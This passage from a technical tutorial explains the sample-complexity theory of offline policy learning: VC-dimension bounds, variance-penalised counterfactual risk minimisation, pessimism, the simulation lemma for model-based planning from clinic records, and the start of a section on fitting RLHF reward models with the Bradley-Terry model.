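| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.4 | 0.65 |

Even with the better bound, learning from bandit feedback takes many records. If the site could see how every visitor would have reacted to every article, the width for a million rules would be 0.009. The site would need about eighty times as many records to reach that width from bandit feedback with probabilities as low as 0.05.

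### Infinitely many rules

Site operators often want to tune a threshold or a set of weights continuously, which makes |Π| infinite. The union bound can still work, because many rules make the same choices for the visitors in the log and so get the same score.

Suppose there are only two articles. The *growth function* G(m) is the largest number of different ways the rules in Π can assign the two articles to m visitors. It is at most 2ᵐ. The *VC dimension* d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest m for which G(m) = 2ᵐ, meaning that the rules can assign the articles to some set of m visitors in every possible combination. The Sauer-Shelah lemma implies that G(m) ≤ (em/d)ᵈ for m ≥ d, so ln G(m) then grows no faster than about d ln m. If there is no largest m, then G(m) = 2ᵐ for every m.

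One example is the class of rules that show the long article to everyone who has been away for at least t hours and the short one to everyone else. The class contains infinitely many rules, one for each t, but they can split m visitors with different absences in only m + 1 ways. No rule in the class gives the long article to the more recent of two visitors and the short one to the other, so the VC dimension is 1.

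G cannot simply replace |Π| in the union bound, because the set of distinguishable rules depends on who is in the log. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by imagining a second log of n records from the same source. If some rule's score is off by ε on the first log, it is probably much more accurate on the second, so the two scores are likely to differ by at least ε/2. Exchanging the i-th records of the two logs does not affect any probability. One can therefore hold all 2n records fixed and let only the exchanges be random. The rules can then make at most G(2n) different sets of choices, and the union bound covers those. With weights up to B, the result is

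P(|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≥ ε for some π in Π) ≤ 4 G(2n) exp( −nε² / (8B²) ).

So ln G(2n), which is at most d ln(2en/d), replaces ln |Π|. For the threshold rules and 100,000 records, ln G(2n) is 12.2, less than the 13.8 for a list of a million rules. The width at B = 20 is nevertheless larger, 0.73 for the threshold rules and 0.19 for the list, because using an imaginary second log in the proof introduces a factor of four in the constants. Sharper proofs remove part of this increase.

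Rules that compare a weighted sum of 20 measurements with a threshold have VC dimension 21, so ln G(2n) is at most 213. For the class of all rules, ln G(2n) is 2n ln 2, which grows in proportion to n, so the width never shrinks as more data are added.

With more than two actions, the *Natarajan dimension* replaces the VC dimension. It is the largest number of situations that can each be assigned two different actions so that, for every way of picking one of the two in each situation, the class contains a rule that makes those picks. With two actions it equals the VC dimension. Policies that choose at random need a *covering number*, the smallest number of representatives needed to approximate every member of the class to a given precision on the records.

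*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent bound of this kind for many actions. It allows the link between situations and rewards to change after the data are collected, by a limited amount in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). The aim is the best average reward under the worst such change. The regret bound is of order κ(Π)/√n, where κ(Π) combines the covering numbers at all levels of precision. The paper also includes a proof that no method can achieve regret of smaller order than √(Natarajan dimension / n). Like most work in the field, the results assume *overlap*, meaning that the old policy gives every action at least some fixed positive probability in every situation.

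### Penalising the variance

The width of 0.085 was for the least favourable rule on the list. A rule that always picks articles the site showed with probability 0.5 has C(π) = 2, and Bernstein's inequality with v = B = 2 gives a width of 0.027. The width is also smaller when clicks are rare, because the variance is at most 20 · J(π) when weights are at most 20. A rule that earns clicks from 5% of visitors therefore has a variance of at most 1 and a width of about 0.020. The site doesn't know J(π) in advance, but it can measure the variance of each rule's weighted rewards in the log.

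Swaminathan and Joachims built a learning method on this idea, called *counterfactual risk minimisation*. They first clip the weights at a maximum M, so that one record with a tiny probability cannot dominate the score. Clipping introduces a bias, but when rewards are never negative it can only lower the expected score, so a lower bound on the clipped value is also a lower bound on J(π). They then apply an empirical version of Bernstein's inequality, due to Maurer and Pontil, which uses the measured variance V̂(π) of the clipped, weighted rewards. In the present notation, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

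J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − √( 18 V̂(π) Q / n ) − 15 M Q / (n − 1).

Here Q is ln(10 𝒩/δ), and 𝒩 is a covering number of the class on 2n records at precision 1/n. The penalty can be read off directly. The last term is the same for every policy, and so is Q, so the policy with the highest guaranteed reward is the one that maximises

Ĵ(π) − λ √( V̂(π) / n )

with λ = √(18Q). Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary importance-weighted choice. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) notes that when the variance is small enough, the last term of the bound dominates, and the width shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

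The theorem supports the form of the penalty better than its size. For a million rules, M = 20, a variance of 20 and 100,000 records, the theorem's bound has a width of 0.32, which is wider than Hoeffding's inequality gives. In practice, Swaminathan and Joachims choose λ by validation on held-out records instead of using the theoretical value.

It also matters which reward counts as zero. Suppose the site recorded complaints as −1 and everything else as 0. A policy that never chose the logged action would get an estimate of 0 with zero variance, the best possible score, even though no record supported it. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore shift the rewards so that the worst possible one is zero, which gives such a policy the lowest score instead.

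The experiments used four standard datasets in which each item, such as a news article or a photograph, can carry several labels. A classifier trained on 5% of the data assigned labels at random according to its own probabilities. The log contained these labels, their probability, and how many were wrong, but not which ones. The proposed algorithm, POEM, then searched for a better policy among those whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item on test data over ten runs.

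| Dataset (number of labels) | Logging policy | No variance penalty | POEM | Classifier trained on the full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (6) | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast (14) | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC (22) | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL (4) | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

The penalty reduced errors on every dataset, and the differences were statistically significant, but the reduction ranged from 22% on TMC to 0.3% on LYRL. With a second optimisation method, which processes the records in small batches, the largest gain was on Scene, from 1.519 to 1.143. Most of the improvement over the logging policy came from the weighting itself. The last column shows how much information bandit feedback loses.

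In another test, on LYRL, POEM's improvement over the logging policy generally shrank as that policy was made less random. When the logging policy was almost deterministic, POEM only matched the rule of always choosing that policy's most probable labels.

### Why pessimism works

The variance penalty is a case of *pessimism*, which means choosing by a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate. The general argument is short. Suppose each policy has its own width b(π), and that with high probability |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ b(π) for all policies at once. Let π̂ maximise Ĵ(π) − b(π). Then for any comparison policy π⋆,

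J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − b(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π⋆) − b(π⋆) ≥ J(π⋆) − 2b(π⋆).

The first and last steps use the widths, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The regret is therefore at most 2b(π⋆), which does not depend on b(π̂). If π̂ had maximised the estimate alone (the *greedy* choice), the same steps would have bounded the regret by b(π⋆) + b(π̂), and b(π̂) can be as large as the largest width in the class.

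Suppose the best rule on the site's list uses only articles that the site showed with probability 0.5, so its width is 0.027. If other rules use articles shown with probability 0.05, regret is guaranteed to be at most 0.11 for the greedy choice and 0.053 for the pessimistic choice. If the other rules use articles shown with probability 0.001, the greedy bound rises to 0.68 and the pessimistic bound stays at 0.053.

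Each improvement in Ĵ(π) − b(π) found by searching harder raises a guaranteed lower bound on the true reward. The true reward may still fall during the search, but not below the bound already reached.

### Overlap for the best policy only

To use this argument with importance weights, one needs widths that are valid for all policies at once, even those whose weights are enormous. Clipping makes the weights manageable, but at the price of a bias. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, found widths that do not need it. They assume that the logged probabilities are known and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their estimate for a deterministic policy starts from any prediction formula r̂ and uses the weights only to correct it:

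r̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + [1/pᵢ if aᵢ = π(xᵢ), otherwise 0] · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))), averaged over the records.

If r̂ comes from separate data, this estimate is unbiased however bad r̂ is, and a good r̂ reduces its variance. The width is β · V(π), where V(π) is roughly the standard deviation of the estimate. It is the largest of three quantities that depend only on the logged situations, actions and probabilities, and the main one is

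(1/n) √( Σ 1/π₀(π(xᵢ)|xᵢ) ).

The multiplier β accounts for the size of the class. With K actions and Natarajan dimension d, it must be at least 10 √(2(d ln(nK²) + ln(16/δ))).

The regret of the pessimistic policy is then at most 2β · V(π⋆) with probability at least 1 − δ, with no overlap condition on any other policy. If p⋆ is the smallest probability that the old policy gave to any action the best policy takes, the regret is of order √( d / (p⋆n) ), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier result for greedy choice, by Kitagawa and Tetenov, replaces p⋆ with the smallest probability that the old policy gave to any action at all. Jin, Ren and colleagues also prove that for any method there is a problem with the given p⋆ on which the method's expected regret is at least 0.12 √( d / (p⋆n) ), provided d/(p⋆n) is at most 1.5.

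If the best policy has poor coverage, the guarantee still holds relative to any other policy π. The regret is at most π's own regret plus 2β · V(π), so it is small if some nearly optimal policy has good coverage. The result also extends to logs from a system that was learning as it ran and showed unpopular articles less and less. If the probability of the best policy's actions at the t-th record falls no faster than t^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the regret is of order √( d / n^(1−γ) ), up to logarithms. Other actions may become rare much faster without affecting this rate.

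The constants are large. For the threshold rules, with 100,000 records and δ = 0.05, β must be at least 61. The bound on the regret would be 0.55 even if the site had shown both articles equally often. Jin, Ren and colleagues tried much smaller values of β in their simulations, between 0.1 and 10.

One simulation had five actions and no information about situations. When the old policy took the best action 90% of the time and the second-best 1%, greedy choice often missed the best action because the second-best had a very noisy average. Pessimism avoided this mistake. When the old policy took the best action 10% of the time and the second-best 80%, both methods missed the best action, but pessimism found the second-best. With equal shares, the methods did about equally well. In a larger simulation where the old policy rarely took the good actions, both methods performed poorly. In another,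 where good and bad actions were alternately rare, a small penalty helped but a large one could do harm.

They also turned 33 real classification datasets into problems of this kind, with a learning system collecting the data. Pessimism did better than greedy choice on many of them, mostly where the probabilities of some actions could become very small.

The method requires the true probabilities with which the logged actions were chosen. A website that randomises by software has them, but the clinic would have to estimate them from the same records of its doctors' choices. The probability of a rare action is hard to estimate, and a small error in it changes the weight a great deal. Jin, Ren and colleagues leave this case open.

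### Is pessimism the best rule?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute the idea that theory singles out pessimism. They study k actions without situations, where action i has nᵢ records, and rules that choose the action with the highest value of

(average reward of action i) + α/√nᵢ.

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it *optimistic*, so that it favours actions with few records. Online learners use optimism to explore, but here there is no later chance to learn from the choice. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless prove that for every α between −√(2 ln(k/δ)) and +√(2 ln(k/δ)), with a suitable δ, the worst-case regret is at most 12 √( ln(k/δ) / n_min ), where n_min is the number of records of the rarest action. No method can have a worst-case regret below a constant times 1/√n_min.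 All these rules are therefore *minimax optimal* up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that their worst-case regret is within that factor of the best possible.

In an example with two actions, one has 10,000 records and the other has one. Their true average rewards differ by 0.5, and rewards have normal noise with standard deviation 1. With α = ±2.72, which corresponds to δ = 0.05, the expected regrets are as follows.

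| Rule | Well-recorded action is better | Rarely recorded action is better |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.0004 | 0.49 |
| Greedy | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Optimistic | 0.49 | 0.0004 |

Pessimism is almost perfect in one case and almost always wrong in the other. Xiao and colleagues use a similar pair of mirror-image problems to prove that no method can be close to the best on every problem. For any method, there is a problem where its regret exceeds that of some other minimax-optimal method by a factor that has no upper limit as the data grow.

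This is consistent with the lower bound of Jin, Ren and colleagues, because the two results take the worst case over different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records for each action and let any action be the best, including the rarest. b(π⋆) can then be as large as the largest width, and pessimism gives no advantage. Jin, Ren and colleagues consider only problems in which the best policy has at least a given coverage, while other policies may have almost none. This excludes the right-hand column of the table, and greedy choice can fail badly on the remaining problems while pessimism cannot.

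Which set is relevant depends on how the data were collected. Optimism does best when the old policy took bad actions often and good ones rarely, which one would not expect of doctors or a commercial website. Xiao and colleagues give a related counting argument. Suppose a random subset of m of the k actions has very many records and the rest have one each. The probability that the regret bound for pessimism is smaller than the one for optimism is at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This lower bound is one half for two actions with one well recorded, and 0.996 for ten actions with five well recorded. Their simulations show the same tendency in the actual regrets.

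Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion under which pessimism does perform better than greedy or optimistic choice. It divides the regret in each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if one already knew which action was best. By this measure, pessimism is optimal up to a factor of order √(ln n), while the other two can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. They present this as describing when pessimism is useful, not as proof that one should always prefer it.

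### When a model of the reward replaces the weights

Importance weighting cannot estimate the reward of an action that never appears in the log. A reward model sometimes can, because it can generalise from other actions. In *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2025) ask how many records this approach needs. They assume that the true reward function r belongs to a known class of functions, and they measure the size of that class by its *pseudo-dimension* d, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions.

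They measure coverage by how well accuracy on the log carries over to a policy π. A *transfer exponent* ρ and a factor A describe this if every function f in the class satisfies

( E_π[r − f] )^(2ρ) ≤ A · E_π₀[(r − f)²].

If C(π) is finite, the Cauchy-Schwarz argument for the coverage coefficient shows that the condition holds with ρ = 1 and A = C(π). The condition can also hold when C(π) is infinite, because it concerns only errors that functions in the class can make. In one of the paper's examples, the old and new policies never take the same action, but each function in the class assigns both policies the same average reward, so no accuracy is lost in going from the old policy to the new one.

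Larger values of the exponent ρ describe harder cases. Suppose actions are numbers between −1 and 1, and the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at an unknown point whose true value is 0. The old policy rarely took small positive actions a, with a density proportional to a³. If the model places the jump at a small positive t, its error for a policy that picks actions uniformly is proportional to t, but its mean squared error on the log is only proportional to t⁴, so ρ is 2.

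For ρ of at least 1 and enough records, Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that the worst-case regret of any method relative to π is at least of order

( A d / n )^(1/(2ρ)).

They also give an algorithm whose regret, with K actions and enough records, is at most of order

( A K d ln(dn) / n )^(1/(2ρ)).

The two bounds differ only in constants, logarithms and the number of actions. If Ad/n is 0.0042, the expression in the lower bound is 0.065 for ρ = 1 and 0.25 for ρ = 2. Halving it requires four times as many records for ρ = 1 and sixteen times as many for ρ = 2. The lower bound does not apply for ρ below 1, and it is unknown whether any method can make full use of such easy transfer when situations vary.

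The algorithm is pessimistic because it evaluates its current policy with the reward function that gives that policy the lowest reward, among all those that fit the log nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then shifts the policy towards actions to which this function assigns high reward, and repeats both steps. It does not require ρ or A as inputs, and its guarantee holds for all comparison policies at once, each with its own ρ and A.

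Unlike importance weighting, this method does not need the logged probabilities, so the clinic could use it. But its guarantee holds only if the class of reward functions contains the true one. If the clinic's formulas leave out an interaction between a drug and the patient's age, even the best formula has an error that more records will not remove.

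## Planning with a model estimated from recorded episodes

The news site makes one choice for each visitor, and that choice has no effect on later visitors. But when a doctor treats a long illness, this month's dose affects the patient's condition next month. Suppose a clinic sees each patient at H = 20 monthly visits. At each visit the patient is in one of S = 100 states, which the clinic defines by test results, and the doctor chooses one of A = 4 doses. Each visit earns a reward between 0 and 1 for the patient's health, so the average total reward J(π) of a policy π lies between 0 and 20.

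A patient in state s who receives dose a at visit t moves to state s′ with probability P_t(s′|s, a). Nothing else in the patient's history affects this probability, which makes the system a *Markov decision process*. The clinic doesn't know these probabilities, but it has n *episodes*, each recording one patient's states, doses and rewards over all 20 visits under the reference policy π₀.

### What a union bound over policies would cost

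A deterministic policy prescribes one dose for each state at each visit, which makes 2,000 prescriptions. There are A^(SH) = 4^2,000 such policies, or about 10^1,204, and ln |Π| is 2,773.

Suppose first that every episode revealed the total reward that the patient would have had under each of these policies. For totals between 0 and H, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a width of ε when

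n = H² ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 1 (5% of the largest possible total), this is about 555,000 episodes. For one policy fixed in advance, it is 738.

Real episodes show only what happened under the doses that the patient received. The clinic could reweight them as the news site does, but the weight of an episode is now a product of 20 ratios, one for each visit. If the doctors chose each dose with probability 1/4, a given deterministic policy agrees with all 20 doses in one episode out of 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, and that episode gets a weight of 4^20. Guaranteeing a width of 1 with Bernstein's inequality then requires about 3 × 10^15 episodes for a single policy and 2.5 × 10^18 for all the policies.

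Covering all the policies multiplies the requirement by about 750 in both calculations, so most of the second figure comes from the weights. If the coverage coefficient for a single visit is C in every state, the coefficient for a whole episode is C^H. Even a policy fairly close to the doctors' habits, with C = 1.5, has a coefficient of about 3,300 for the whole episode. *From OPE to Uniform OPE* (Wang, 2021) calls this exponential growth the curse of horizon.

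### One set of transition errors for all policies

The clinic can avoid the product of weights by estimating the transition probabilities. The estimate P̂_t(s′|s, a) is the share of patients who moved to s′ among those who were in state s at visit t and received dose a. The clinic can use these estimates to calculate its surrogate reward Ĵ(π), the average total reward of any policy π under the estimated probabilities. Every record in which the doctor gave the dose that π prescribes helps to evaluate π, even if the doctor departed from π at that patient's other visits.

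The model has H·S·A = 8,000 *rows*, one for each combination of visit, state and dose. Each row is a probability distribution over 100 next states. Two steps turn errors in the rows into a bound for all policies.

The first step bounds the distance between each estimated row and the true one,

‖P̂ − P‖₁ = Σ |P̂(s′) − P(s′)|, summed over all next states s′.

This distance is twice the largest amount by which the estimate overstates the probability of any set of next states. There are 2^S such sets. If a row rests on m records, Hoeffding's inequality says that the estimate overstates the probability of one particular set by u or more with probability at most exp(−2mu²). A union bound over all the sets in all the rows then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every row is within

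ε_T = √( 2 (S ln 2 + ln(HSA/δ)) / m )

of the truth. The expression in the inner brackets is 81 here. It takes the place of the 2,776 that the union bound over policies required, because the clinic is now covering the possible errors of one model and no longer has to count the policies.

The second step is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 for the study of exploration. Suppose every row is within ε_T of the truth and every average reward within ε_R. Then for every policy π,

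|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H ε_R + H(H − 1) ε_T / 4.

The proof works backwards from the last visit. Let V_t(s) be the average reward that π collects from visit t onwards, starting in state s, and let V̂_t(s) be the same quantity in the model. Both consist of the reward at visit t and the average of what follows, so for the dose that π prescribes,

V_t(s) − V̂_t(s) = (r − r̂) + Σ (P − P̂) V_{t+1} + Σ P̂ (V_{t+1} − V̂_{t+1}),

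where the sums run over next states. The first term is at most ε_R in size. In the second, V_{t+1} lies between 0 and H − t, since H − t visits remain. Subtracting the constant (H − t)/2 from it changes nothing, because P and P̂ both sum to 1, and it leaves a quantity no larger than (H − t)/2. The second term is therefore at most ε_T (H − t)/2. The third is an average of the errors at the next visit, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Each visit thus adds at most ε_R + ε_T (H − t)/2, and adding this up from t = 1 to H gives the lemma. If π chooses doses at random, one averages over the doses as well.

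The proof does not depend on which policy π is or how the clinic found it. Once the rows are accurate, the bound holds for all 10^1,204 deterministic policies and for the infinitely many random ones. To guarantee a value error of at most 1, ε_T must be 1/95, which takes about 1.5 million records per row. If all combinations of state and dose are equally common, the clinic needs about 590 million episodes, four billion times fewer than with importance weights.

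### How errors build up over the steps

An error in a reward affects the total only at the visit where it occurs, so errors of 0.01 at each of 20 visits add up to 0.2. An error in a transition probability can put a patient in the wrong state for the rest of the episode, and the loss can be as large as the number of visits left. The bound therefore grows with the square of the number of visits, H. For ε_T = 0.01, it is 0.95 over 20 visits and 3.9 over 40, or 4.8% and 9.8% of the largest possible total.

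For large errors the simple form overstates the damage. The recursion allows the model to misplace fresh probability at every step, even after it has misplaced everything there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead follow the probability that the model and the true process still share. At each step at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it remains shared, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t is left. Only the rest can cause errors in value. With known rewards, their bound is

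H − (2/ε_T) · (1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H).

| Transition error ε_T | Simple form, H = 20 | Lobel and Parr, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 16.0 |

The last entry in the middle column is impossible, since no total exceeds 20. Lobel and Parr also give an example that meets their bound exactly. Suppose healthy patients stay healthy forever and earn 1 at each visit, but in the model they have a 0.5% chance at every visit of falling permanently ill and earning nothing from then on. Here ε_T is 0.01, the true total is 20 and the model's total is 19.08.

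*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this tightness that improvements must come from a better objective for learning the model, not from a sharper analysis of the gap. This is right if only the size of the errors is known. But the errors in the example are all in the same direction, whereas sampling errors are random and partly cancel. An analysis that uses this cancellation can give a much tighter bound than the lemma for the same estimated model.

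### Uniform off-policy evaluation

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of a policy from records that another policy produced. In *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Bai and Wang (2020) study how many episodes a uniform error bound of width ε requires for a given class of policies.

Their answers depend on coverage, measured by d_m, the smallest probability at any visit with which the reference policy produces a combination of state and action that can appear in the records. They also assume that the reference policy can reach every state that some other policy could reach. The rarest row then has about n·d_m records. With probability at least 1 − HSA · exp(−n d_m/8), every row has at least half its expected number. If all 400 combinations of state and dose can occur at each visit, d_m is at most 1/400.

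Yin and colleagues use the estimated model described above to study three classes of policies. The first contains every policy, including random ones, and the second contains only deterministic policies. The third is a *local* class of policies that do almost as well in the model as the model's best policy. The table gives the order of the number of episodes needed for each class, without constants and logarithms, and its value for ε = 1 and d_m = 1/400.

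| Policies covered | Order of n | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy | H² / (d_m ε²) | 160,000 |
| Local class | H³ / (d_m ε²) | 3.2 million |
| All deterministic policies | H³S / (d_m ε²) | 320 million |
| All policies | H⁴S / (d_m ε²) | 6.4 billion |

For comparison, the paper gives a sample size of H⁴S²/(d_m ε²) for the simulation lemma if one bounds each of the S probabilities in a row of the transition matrix separately. A sharper argument, like the one above that uses sets of next states, reduces the S² to S.

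The third row of the table comes from a plain union bound over all A^(SH) policies. The bound for a fixed policy contributes a factor of H² to the sample size, and the logarithm of the number of policies is SH ln A, so their product is of order H³S. The union bound therefore needs less data here than the simulation lemma, provided that every policy's value comes from the shared model. It was impractical earlier because each policy was evaluated by weighting whole episodes.

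The third row's bound also covers random policies. Changing the action probabilities in one state at one visit changes both J and Ĵ linearly, so no random policy can have a larger error than the worst deterministic one.

### Why the best plan is easier than all plans

The clinic wants a good policy and doesn't need to know the value of every bad one. It can find the best policy in the model by working backwards from the last visit, picking the best dose in each state given the values already computed for later visits. This takes only 2,000 comparisons of four doses each and gives the model's exact maximum over all 10^1,204 policies. Even though the policy is chosen from all of them, Yin and colleagues prove that H³/(d_m ε²) episodes are enough to keep its regret below ε, up to constants and logarithms.

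It helps to begin with one fixed policy. Unrolling the recursion in the lemma's proof shows that, when the rewards are known, the error in its value is a sum over visits of terms like

Σ (P̂ − P) V_{t+1}.

For a fixed policy, V_{t+1} is a fixed function of the next state. The clinic only needs the average of that function to be accurate, so many individual probabilities can be very inaccurate without causing a problem, and the factor S disappears. The errors at different visits are uncorrelated, so their variances add, whereas the lemma adds their largest possible sizes. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4, which bounds the sum of the variances of the V_{t+1} along the episode. The standard deviation of Ĵ(π) is therefore at most about H/(2√(n d_m)), which gives the H² in the first row of the table.

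This argument does not carry over directly to the model's best policy, because that policy depends on the records. But that policy's value from visit t + 1 onwards, as the clinic computes it, depends essentially only on the records of later visits. At visit t, it can therefore be treated as a fixed function again, and a union bound over the 8,000 rows is enough. However, the policy's path through the states depends on the errors, so they may no longer cancel from one visit to the next. The additional factor H arises because H standard deviations whose squares sum to H²/4 add up to at most √H · H/2.

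Choosing the best of 10^1,204 policies therefore takes about H = 20 times as many episodes as evaluating one fixed policy, a factor far smaller than ln |Π| = 2,773. The size of the policy class is a poor measure of difficulty here because all the policies' errors come from the same 8,000 rows, and the clinic's planning procedure uses those rows in a very restricted way.

In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of H³/(d_m ε²) episodes to find a good policy. To prove this, Yin and colleagues construct a process in which most states pose a separate guessing problem at each of many steps. In each problem, one action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good state. The process never leaves that state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step in the second half of the episode. Solving one problem gives no information about the others, and learning enough of the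 answers takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes. They then add a first decision that leads either to these problems or to a state that never gives any reward. If the reference policy reaches the problems with probability ½·d_m·SA, most episodes give no information about the answers, and the number of episodes needed rises to order H³/(d_m ε²). The same lower bound applies to uniform evaluation, since accurate values for all policies would let the clinic find a good one.

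A small simulation used two states, two actions and 2,048 episodes, with 100 repetitions for each horizon H. The error for a fixed policy grew in proportion to H, and the regret of the planned policy grew like H^1.5. Both rates match the theory, since the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the error at a fixed number of episodes.

### When the transitions are the same at every visit

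If a dose has the same effect at every visit, the clinic can pool its records over visits, and each episode then provides up to H observations of the same 400 rows. Yin and Wang (2021) show in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy then falls to order H²/(d_m ε²), which again matches a lower bound. Here d_m is now the smallest probability averaged over visits. In the example, the number of episodes falls from 3.2 million to 160,000.

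Pooling makes the proof harder because the computed value at visit t + 1 now depends on the same estimated row whose error must be bounded at visit t. Yin and Wang avoid this dependence with a modified process in which the patient never leaves one state s. The rewards in s are chosen so that, under the true transition probabilities, the best achievable value of every state is unchanged. Values computed in the modified model don't use the estimated rows for s, so those rows can be treated as independent of the values, and the difference between the two models is small.

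The result holds for any policy whose value in the model is within √(H/S) of the best at every visit and in every state. This tolerance is 0.45 in the example, compared with (√H)/S, or 0.045, in the earlier paper. The clinic can therefore stop its planning algorithm early without losing the guarantee.

Yin and Wang also prove that any method that works through an estimated model needs at least order H²S/(d_m ε²) episodes to cover all policies, so such methods cannot avoid the factor S. To see why, suppose there are two visits, and in every state at the second visit one dose earns 1 and another earns 0. A policy can collect the reward in exactly those states whose probability the model overstates, and the model then overestimates its value by half the distance ‖P̂ − P‖₁. This is the policy that the model overrates most, but a clinic that maximises Ĵ would instead prescribe the dose that earns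 1 in every state.

The same records can be used for several reward functions, for example if the clinic later decides to give side effects more weight. For |R| reward functions fixed in advance, the number of episodes required becomes H² ln|R|/(d_m ε²). More exactly, ln|R| is added to a logarithm already in the requirement, about 12 in the example, so a million reward functions only roughly double the number of episodes. Covering every possible reward function requires H²S/(d_m ε²) episodes, the same order as covering every policy.

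### The price of coverage

All these results contain 1/d_m, and so do the lower bounds. If the rarest combination of state and dose has a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 400, the bounds require 25 times as many episodes. d_m also tends to shrink as the number of steps grows. Suppose patients reach a certain state only after ten high doses in a row, and the doctors choose a high dose one time in ten. The state then occurs in at most one episode in ten billion. Using a model therefore removes the exponential growth from the weights, but 1/d_m can still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

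*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma that shows the same dependence. In this version, the model only has to be accurate on average over the situations that the data-collecting policy produced, but the bound gains a term for how far the new policy departs from the data-collecting one.

Evaluating every policy requires full coverage, but finding a good one can require less. Yin and Wang cite work, including a 2021 paper by Rashidinejad and colleagues, that requires the records to cover only the states and actions the best policy visits. Pessimism helped with single decisions under a similar condition.

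The shared model also requires each state to include everything that affects what happens next. If the clinic's 100 states leave out whether a patient takes the tablets, the estimated rows mix two kinds of patient, and the errors may not shrink with more records. Adding the patient's whole history to the state would solve this, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the number of visits. Wang cites a result by Jiang and Li that no estimator can avoid exponential dependence on H in this general case.

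## A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons

In every case so far, the records contained a number for each outcome, but for many goals nobody can supply one. Suppose a company wants its language model to answer customers' questions more helpfully. Raters find it hard to put a number on helpfulness, but they can usually say which of two answers is better. The company takes 10,000 questions, has the model write two answers to each, and asks a rater to pick the more helpful one. It then trains a function r̂(x, a) to predict these choices and adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly under r̂. The trained function is called a *reward model*, and the whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which is part of how ChatGPT was made.

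In the notation used so far, the question is the situation x, the answer is the action a, and the company's existing model is the reference policy π₀.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn rewards from choices, one has to assume how the choices depend on the rewards. The usual assumption is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a beats b | x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

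Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so the model also sets the unit of reward.

Each function in a class R of candidate reward functions gives some probability to the choices that the raters actually made. *Maximum likelihood* picks the function for which this probability is highest, which is the one that maximises

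Σ ln σ( r(xᵢ, winnerᵢ) − r(xᵢ, loserᵢ) ).

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to the reward function changes none of these probabilities. The constant can differ between questions. Comparisons therefore can't show whether the answers to one question are better than the answers to another, or whether the best available answer is good. They can still show which answer to choose. Regret compares two policies on the same questions, so a constant added to the reward of every answer to a question cancels out.

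### The error bound for a finite class

Suppose R is finite and contains the true reward r, and the comparisons are independent. For a function s in R, let p_s(y) be the probability that it gives to the choice y, and let p_r(y) be the true probability. The *squared Hellinger distance* between the two is

h²(s) = E[ ½ Σ (√p_s(y) − √p_r(y))² ] = 1 − E[ Σ √(p_s(y) p_r(y)) ],

where the sums run over the two possible choices and the average is over questions and pairs of answers from π₀.

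Let L_s be the product of √(p_s(yᵢ)/p_r(yᵢ)) over all n records. It exceeds 1 when s explains the data better than the truth does. For one record, the average of this square root is Σ p_r √(p_s/p_r) = Σ √(p_s p_r), which comes to 1 − h²(s) when averaged over questions and pairs. Since the records are independent,

E[L_s] = (1 − h²(s))ⁿ ≤ exp(−n h²(s)).

By Markov's inequality, the probability that L_s reaches (|R|/δ) · exp(−n h²(s)) is at most δ/|R|. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ no function in R reaches its own threshold. The fitted function r̂ has at least the likelihood of r, because r is in the class, so L_r̂ is at least 1. Its threshold must therefore be greater than 1, which gives

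h²(r̂) ≤ ln(|R|/δ) / n.

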